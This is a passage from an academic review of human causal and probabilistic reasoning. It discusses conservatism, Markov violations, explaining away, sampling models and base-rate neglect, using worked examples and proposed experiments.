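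One advantage of leaving these answers out is that random error is less likely to explain the link between low confidence and weak answers. If people guess at random between 50% and 100% when the correct answer is 75%, their guesses average 75%. On such questions, random scatter alone among the remaining answers would not look like conservatism.

A more serious problem is that the experiments could hardly detect small effects. In the second experiment, the 12.6-point gap has a standard error of 1.4 points when all three deadlines are combined. If each deadline contributed equally, the difference in the gap between two deadlines would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the experiment could not reliably detect a 5-point increase in violations. In the first experiment, the largest change in conservatism was 1.5 points. Even if the errors share a source, a proportionate change in the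 Markov violations would probably have been too small to detect.

### Answers of exactly 50%

The original mutation sampler can explain why hurried people might be more conservative. With less time, more sampling runs fail to reach a relevant state, so more answers default to 50%. Kolvoort and colleagues checked this by counting the answers between 49.5% and 50.5% in both experiments. These made up 5.1% of the total, and the deadlines had no significant effect on their number (Bayes factor of 4 against an effect).

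A default answer is typically 20 to 25 points closer to 50% than the correct answer. To raise average conservatism by 1.5 points, about 6 or 7 more answers in every hundred would have to be defaults, which would more than double their number. The test had a reasonable chance of detecting such an increase, but it could still have missed some defaults, because a person who aims a joystick at 50% may hit 48%.

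Kolvoort and colleagues propose that people have a prior over answers, a general idea of what a good answer to such questions looks like, and combine it with what they work out from the question. If the clues agree, the answer depends mostly on what they work out. If the clues conflict or time is short, they work out less, and the prior pulls their answer further towards 50%. On this account, a confidence rating indicates how much the prior contributed.

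Kolvoort and colleagues (2023) built a prior of this kind into the Bayesian mutation sampler. The prior gives the model a separate source of conservatism, although the model's other errors still come partly from short runs. Not all sampling models, therefore, attribute these errors to a single source.

The prior doesn't completely separate the errors, either. Suppose the correct answer is .75, and people give the evidence a weight of .9 when Y and Z are both high but only .6 when Z is low. They will answer .725 and .65, a Markov violation of 7.5 points. If a short deadline halves the evidence they can gather, the weights fall to .82 and .43, the answers become .70 and .61, and the violation grows to about 10 points. A prior that acts more strongly on conflict questions therefore predicts that deadlines will have some effect on Markov violations, but the effect is too small for these experiments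 to rule out.

### Replies from the sampling view

Defenders of the mutation sampler can question whether the deadlines reduced the number of states people imagined. Davis and Rehder assume a limited capacity for imagining states, but they don't say how long each state takes. On questions with one known variable, people took between 4 and 5 seconds on average across the three deadlines. They rarely came near the 20-second limit, and in the first experiment they missed a deadline only 19 times. If people stop after a few seconds anyway, a 6-second deadline may not reduce the number of states they imagine by much.

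The size of the predicted change also depends on how many states people normally imagine. In the common cause network with pooled visits, cutting a run from 12 states to 6 raises the Markov violation from 4.5 to 8.5 points, but cutting it from 50 to 40 raises the violation only from 1.1 to 1.4. The fitted runs in the Bayesian version had median lengths of 50 states for the longest deadline and 40 for the shortest, so that model predicts almost no visible change. But in runs that long, the starting states explain little of the Markov violations.

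Another reply is that the important error happens before a deadline can affect it. Rehder describes the prototype states as the product of a superficial but efficient look at the network that ignores the direction of the arrows. People could take this look in the first second or two under any deadline. But the starting state should still have more influence after a short sampling run than after a long one, so this reply works only if the deadline doesn't shorten the run.

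Rules of thumb have a similar defence. If people just count the variables that are present and subtract the ones that are absent, six seconds is plenty of time, and Kolvoort and colleagues accept that deadlines might not affect such a quick tally. They add that conflict aversion and ambiguity aversion might be more sensitive to time because they seem more closely related to uncertainty. But both of those rules also contribute to Markov violations and failures to explain away, so a change in either should have affected all three errors.

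*Variability in causal judgments* (Kolvoort, Davis and colleagues, 2021) found that how much a person's answers vary is related to how far those answers violate the Markov condition. We would expect this if both result from imagining a new set of cases each time, or if both result partly from misread memories.

### Better evidence for separate sources

Kolvoort and colleagues also argue that the errors are different in kind, because a single judgment can be conservative, whereas Markov violations and failures to explain away are wrong relations between two or more judgments. Researchers do define the errors this way, but one cause can produce errors of different kinds. For example, a pull towards 50% makes single judgments conservative and also shrinks the difference between judgments that explaining away requires.

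The size of the errors is more informative. When the students learned that the other cause was absent, they changed their answers by only 0.46 points, when the correct change was 28.6. To produce this, a pull towards 50% would have to remove about 98% of every answer's distance from 50%, leaving all of the answers within a point of the middle. But the students' answers were on average only 4.9 points too close to it. A pull towards 50% also can't explain why their answers rose when they should have dropped by 11.4 points. Whatever made the answers conservative can therefore account for only a small part of the failure to explain away.

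Guessing could in principle connect weak answers with Markov violations. If people more often guess by answering 50% when the clues conflict, their average answer will drop on those questions, even when one of the clues is irrelevant. In *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments*, people answered 50% most often when the clues conflicted and least often when they agreed. But even when guessing rates could differ between types of question, the models in which people otherwise reason correctly predicted practically no Markov violations. Guessing evidently did not explain most of the error, although the fitting procedure penalised extra guessing rates and so may have hidden some differences between questions.

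In Rehder's four-variable experiment, an inhibitory link nearly removed the Markov violations, which suggests a way to test whether conservatism can occur without them. If the same students' answers to questions with one clue were still too close to 50%, that would show that it can, and would count against any theory that makes one error a by-product of the other. It would not refute the mutation sampler, because short runs of the sampler can miss relevant states wherever they start.

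These results make it unlikely that one mechanism accounts for most of each of the three errors. The errors may still have something in common, and the results leave open whether Markov violations and failures to explain away share a source. The deadlines affected neither, but the two errors could be insensitive to time for different reasons.

### An experiment that could decide

A better test would put more time pressure on the hypothesized sampling process. Researchers could let people read the known variables at their own pace, start the clock only when the question appears, and set each person's deadline at half the time they usually need. If people normally imagine about a dozen states and the deadline halves that number, the original mutation sampler predicts that Markov violations will grow by about 4 points and that more answers will be exactly 50%. If conservatism has a separate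 source, answers should move towards 50% while Markov violations stay the same or shrink a little.

With the precision of the second experiment, a study would need about 100 people to have a good chance of detecting a 4-point change. Repeating each question in disguised form would reduce that number and show whether a person's weak average comes from a few guesses or from consistently cautious answers. The analysis should include answers on the wrong side of 50%, and participants should rate their confidence by saying how likely their answer is to be within, say, five points of the correct one.

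Half of the participants could also practise beforehand on unrelated problems with extreme answers, which should weaken a prior over answers. If practice made people give more extreme answers to one-clue questions but they still failed to explain away, the two errors would need different explanations. Researchers would have to include some questions whose correct answer is close to 50%, to check that the practice had not simply taught people to use bigger numbers.

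## Are judgments pulled towards 50%, the base rate or the earlier belief?

People who are unsure of an answer may fall back on a general idea of what such answers look like, which is 50% in most of the explanations so far. But they could also fall back on the base rate, or on what they believed just before the latest clue. These possibilities are hard to distinguish in the standard causal experiments, because nearly every variable in the 32-case networks has a base rate of 50%. People in these experiments also see all the clues at once and answer once, so the base rate is the only earlier belief they could have.

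### A rare cause

Suppose a common cause Y is present in only 10% of cases. Each of its effects, X and Z, occurs with probability .90 when Y is present and .10 when it is absent. Finding that an effect is present multiplies the odds of Y by nine, and finding that it is absent divides them by nine. Three people know these probabilities and learn about the effects one at a time. Each gives a judgment halfway between the correct answer and a different reference point, which is either 50%, the base rate or the person's earlier belief.

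| Known | Correct answer | Pulled to 50% | Pulled to the base rate | Pulled to the earlier belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X present | .50 | .50 | .30 | .30 |
| X present, then Z present | .90 | .70 | .50 | .60 |
| X present, then Z absent | .10 | .30 | .10 | .20 |
| X absent | .01 | .26 | .06 | .06 |

The bottom row shows the difference between the pulls most clearly. The absence of X is evidence against Y, but the person pulled to 50% answers .26, well above the base rate of .10, while the other two answer below .10. If Y had a base rate of .50, the columns for 50% and the base rate would be identical in every row.

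The weights in Grether's regression, c for the evidence and d for the prior odds, also help tell these pulls apart. A pull towards the earlier belief lowers c but leaves d at about 1, while a pull of the whole answer towards 50% lowers both. In urn experiments where people answered after every draw, the averages were .53 for c and .88 for d, which looks more like a pull towards the earlier belief. In Enke and Graeber's urn task, where people answered only once, both weights fell as doubt rose, as they would if doubt pulled answers towards 50%.

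### Too much from weak evidence, too little from strong

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people's answers are too extreme when the evidence is weak enough. None of the three pulls can make a first answer too extreme when the base rate is even, because all three then pull it towards 50%.

In Augenblick and colleagues' first experiment, a computer chose one of two decks at random and showed the participant one card from it. One deck had more spades than diamonds, and the other had the reverse proportions. Each of the 500 participants did this 12 times, stating the probability that the card came from each deck. The more common suit made up from just over 50% to 95% of the cards, whereas in earlier single-draw studies it had always made up at least 60%.

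Nearly everyone revised their judgments in the right direction, but participants treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong as it was. The table shows answers calculated from the fitted curve.

| Share of the commoner suit (and correct answer) | Answer from the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 52% | 53% |
| 60% | 61% |
| 75% | 72% |
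| 90% | 83% |
| 95% | 88% |

If *S* is the strength of the evidence, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the curve is:

perceived strength = .88 × *S*^.76

This is a weighted average on a logarithmic scale, with a weight of .76 on the true strength of the evidence and .24 on a fixed middle strength, that of a card from a 64/36 deck. In the extreme case, a person who sees a spade but has no idea how informative it is would treat every deck as 64/36. They would always answer 64%, which is too high for a 55/45 deck and too low for a 90/10 deck. Both errors therefore come from a pull towards the same moderate *change* in belief.

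The overreaction is tiny in percentage points. When the evidence is very weak, answering 51% instead of 50.5% doubles its implied strength, so a preference for round numbers might explain the overreaction. Augenblick and colleagues argue against this explanation because they found much the same pattern with a base rate of 33.3%, which isn't a round number. When the card was completely uninformative, 96% of participants answered exactly 50%, so they didn't simply feel obliged to change their answer.

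The 33.3% comes from a second experiment with 500 people and two, three or four equally likely decks. The estimated d was .98, and people did not neglect the base rate when the evidence was weak. These results count against a pull to 50%. If the base rate is 25% and the card gives almost no evidence, someone who moves just a fifth of the way to 50% answers 30%, which implies a d of .77. However, someone who knows nothing about four decks and divides 100% equally among them also answers 25%, so the experiment can't distinguish a pull to the base rate from a pull to an even split.

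Doubt also plays a role. The pattern was stronger among people whose answers varied more, people who scored low on a test of cognitive reflection, and people who said they were less certain, though this last result was only marginally significant. In Enke and Graeber's model, doubt keeps people near a default answer. Augenblick and colleagues think this happens only when people are unsure which way the evidence points, and that when people know the direction but not the strength, doubt makes them overreact to weak evidence.

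The pattern also appears outside card experiments. Another 500 people, all basketball fans, estimated a team's chance of winning as a game unfolded. They overreacted to a basket in the first quarter and underreacted to one in the fourth, when it matters more. Prices in betting and options markets also moved too much long before the outcome, but not close to it. Augenblick and colleagues say that an experiment in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) confirmed many of their findings with cards.

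Griffin and Tversky (2012), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, present a related but older account, first published in 1992. As Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues (2001) describe it in *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets*, people attend too much to the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) and too little to its weight (how reliable it is). In a sample, the strength is the proportion and the weight is the sample size. With 60/40 urns, three *a*s out of three should make a person 77% sure of the urn with more *a*s, and 12 out of 20 should make them 84% sure. But the small sample looks more convincing because every draw was an *a*. People who go by the proportion will therefore be overconfident after small, lopsided samples and underconfident after large, moderate ones.

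This effect is separate from the one in the table, which concerns a single card. Augenblick and colleagues found both effects. Their participants reacted less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength, and the reduction was about equally large for weak and strong evidence.

One clue in the 32-case common cause network is as strong as a card from a 75/25 deck, and two agreeing clues are as strong as a card from a 90/10 deck. Both are stronger than a card from a 64/36 deck, the point at which people switch from overreacting to underreacting. The weak inferences in such experiments could therefore result from researchers' choice of strong links. With links of .55 and .45, people should overreact, but only by a point or two, so an experiment would need hundreds of participants to detect the overreaction.

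The mosquito experiment seems to contradict this, since most people said that nothing had changed when the correct change was only 4 or 5 points. But in explaining away, it isn't obvious whether the probability should go up or down, and someone who doesn't know which has good reason to leave their judgment unchanged.

People can also overreact because of what they are asked to judge. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) found that participants underreacted to signals when inferring the underlying state but overreacted when forecasting outcomes. The common cause network shows one way this could happen. A high Z makes a high Y 75% likely but a high X only 62.5% likely, because the evidence passes through a second imperfect link. Someone who answers 70% to both questions has underreacted about Y and overreacted about X. If all answers were pulled towards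 50%, both would be too weak.

### Neglecting the base rate

People who neglect the base rate often move too far from it. In the experiment by Esponda and colleagues, the base rate was 15% and the correct answer was 41%, but people at first answered 64% on average. A pull towards the base rate or the earlier belief would have kept their average below 41%, and a pull towards 50% would have left it between 41% and 50%.

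People can neglect the base rate and underweight the evidence at the same time. In the rare-cause example, someone with a c of .70 and a d of .60 answers .55 when X is present, above the correct .50. Their answer is too far from the base rate even though they are conservative about the evidence.

Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum reported in 2007 that people neglect the base rate less when the mammogram problem gives a cause for false positives. In this problem, people estimate how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. Suppose 1% of women have cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 15% of those without it. Out of 10,000 women, 80 with cancer and 1,485 without it test positive, so the correct answer is about 5%. Someone who ignores the 1% base rate but uses the other two figures would answer about 84%.

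In the causal version, for example, 30% of women have a benign cyst and half of those women test positive, which again comes to 15%. The problem now describes a common effect network, in which the cyst is a rival explanation for the positive result. Krynski and Tenenbaum argued that people reason with causal models and neglect statistics that have no clear place in them.

Later studies have only partly replicated the benefit. Shengelia and Lagnado (2021), in *Are Jurors Intuitive Statisticians?*, note that Krynski and Tenenbaum's participants did not become fully accurate, and that their answers improved mainly in direction. They also describe a later study in which causal explanations for false positives drew people's attention to the statistics but did not make their judgments more accurate. An older claim, that people use base rates more when the base rates have causal implications, has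 also had mixed support. Steven Sloman reported in 2005 that he could not replicate it with one of Kahneman and Tversky's problems.

Hayes, Hawkins and colleagues (2014), in *The role of causal models in multiple judgments under uncertainty*, found a different benefit. People's estimates were more stable over several observations when they had a causal explanation for false positives. This stability can be sensible, because if a cyst would produce the same result every time, a second positive test adds little evidence of cancer. By contrast, if false positives are random errors, a second positive raises the probability of cancer from 5% to 22%. A causal explanation seems to change how people interpret the numbers more reliably than it helps them combine the numbers correctly.

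### Beliefs about which network is correct

In the tasks described so far, researchers either told people how the evidence arises or gave them a network and let them learn this. People can also be conservative in another sense, by being slow to change their minds about the network itself. A pull towards the earlier belief has the most direct support in this case.

In *Conservative Forgetful Scholars*, Bramley, Lagnado and Speekenbrink (2015) asked 139 people online to work out the causal links among three circles. In each test, participants could fix circles on or off and then see which others came on. A link worked 80% of the time, and circles came on by themselves 10% of the time. Participants had 12 tests for each of five networks. After each test they could mark the links they believed in, and they earned 20 cents for every pair of circles they had right at the end.

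The model that best fitted 103 of the 139 people departs from Bayes' rule in two ways. Before each update, forgetting mixes a person's beliefs with an even spread over all 25 possible networks. Conservatism then gives more weight to networks that match the links the person has already marked. Suppose someone is 80% sure of one network and has marked its links. With the median estimates, forgetting cuts their confidence to 18%. Conservatism then multiplies the odds of that network by about ten, which raises their confidence to 69%.

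Forgetting therefore pulls a person towards the middle, while conservatism pulls the same person towards their earlier judgment. A learner who is conservative in this sense can be very confident. Bramley and colleagues argue that the combination is reasonable, because someone who has forgotten the evidence for a link can still assume they had a good reason for marking it. More forgetful people were also more conservative (a correlation of .43). But marking was optional until the last test, so people who had changed their minds without updating their marks would also look conservative.

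In the first experiment, 20 of 79 people identified the chain A→B→C correctly, but 18 mistakenly added a direct link from A to C. Anyone who believes in that link should treat A as informative about C even when B is known, which violates the Markov condition for the correct chain.

A later paper, *Staying afloat on Neurath's boat* (2015), proposes that learners keep a single network, rather than probabilities over many, and search for improvements by making local changes to it. Each new guess starts from the last one and so resembles it, much as each imagined state does in the mutation sampler. On this account, conservatism doesn't require a preference for old beliefs. In two experiments with three and four variables, people's guesses depended on their earlier ones. Conservatism also appears when people learn from the timing of events. In *The order of things* (2014), models with conservative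 updating closely fitted people's judgments of causal structure.

People can be slow to believe in a causal link even when they can see all the evidence. Kale, Wu and Hullman (2021), in *Causal Support*, showed people tables and charts of how many patients had received a treatment, carried a gene and developed a disease. In the first experiment, 408 people divided 100 votes between two explanations, that the treatment prevents the disease and that it doesn't. The correct division came from causal support, the logarithm of the Bayesian odds for one explanation over the other. In the second experiment, 519 people chose among four explanations, including one in which the gene distorted the apparent effect of the treatment.

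Kale and colleagues measured how much people's log odds rose for each unit of causal support. This slope should be 1, but it was far below 1 with every display. Here, "conservative" would mean a low slope, similar to a low c. People were especially insensitive to sample size, as Griffin and Tversky's account would predict. In the second experiment, only 29% of those who gave a usable description of their strategy mentioned sample size.

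However, the slope exaggerates the error. With 1,500 patients and the strongest treatment effect in the first experiment, a rough calculation puts the benchmark log odds at about 20, or odds of hundreds of millions to one. Someone who gives 99 of the 100 votes to the treatment is nearly right for any practical purpose, but their log odds are only 4.6, less than a quarter of the benchmark.

People's answers to uninformative data show more clearly what their judgments are pulled towards. When the data favoured neither explanation, people gave the treatment fewer than half the votes with four of the five displays. In the second experiment, they also gave too few votes to the most complex explanation with every display except the text table. Their judgments were therefore pulled towards a split that favoured fewer causal links, rather than an even one. Marchant and colleagues made a similar assumption,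 that people give some weight to a network with no links.

### A legal case with rare causes

Shengelia and Lagnado come closest to testing a causal network with uneven base rates. They based their experiment on a real English case in which doctors suspected parents of abusing a baby who turned out to have a rare blood disorder. The 127 participants learned that, among children admitted with bleeding from the mouth, 1 in 100 had been abused and 1 in 1,000 had the disorder. They then learned of bruises, an X-ray report of fractures, a positive blood test for the disorder, and a second expert's opinion that there were no fractures. After each step they judged the probability of abuse and of the disorder.

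At the end, participants also said how likely each piece of evidence was under each condition. Shengelia and Lagnado used these answers to build a network for each person and compared the person's judgments with it. A judgment is conservative here if it changes too little for the evidence. People changed their judgments in the right direction but misjudged how much the evidence should count. Differences between their causal models accounted for part of the error.

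Shengelia and Lagnado measured updating in percentage points, which can be misleading when base rates are low. Suppose bruises are five times as likely with abuse as without it. A person who starts at 1% should move to about 5%, a change of 4 points. Someone who ignores the base rate and starts at 50%, but treats the bruises as only twice as likely with abuse, moves 17 points to 67%, despite underweighting the evidence. To tell neglect of the base rate from underweighting of the evidence, researchers need to look at both the starting point and the change in odds.

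### What uneven base rates would add

No single target fits all these results. They count most clearly against the idea that people work out an answer and then shrink it towards 50%, whether from doubt or from a dislike of extreme numbers. Doubt is still a good explanation of weak inference if it affects how strong people think a clue is, but base-rate neglect then needs a separate explanation. When people revise a belief step by step, their earlier judgment also limits how far they move.

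Causal networks could still be different. If only the two causes produced the effect, about 18% of the microbes with rare causes had it, so a pull towards 50% or the base rate should have lowered people's estimates when they knew one cause was present. Their estimates averaged 76%, and the correct answer was 75%. This hints that there was no such pull, but it is only one average of widely scattered answers.

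A proper test could use the rare-cause network above, with Y present in 10%, 50% or 90% of cases, depending on the group. Some people would answer after each clue and others only once, after seeing both. The researchers would first ask everyone for the base rate, to check that they had learned it. They would also include some weak causal links.

The answer when X is absent would then be especially informative, because people with a default of 50% should often answer above .10, while people who doubt that the links exist should stay between .01 and .10 if they accept the base rate. The original mutation sampler predicts answers that are too high, because half of its runs start with Y and both effects present, which is true in only 8% of cases. Its defenders could reply that people start from that state less often when the cause is rare, but they would have to say how much less often before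 seeing the answers.
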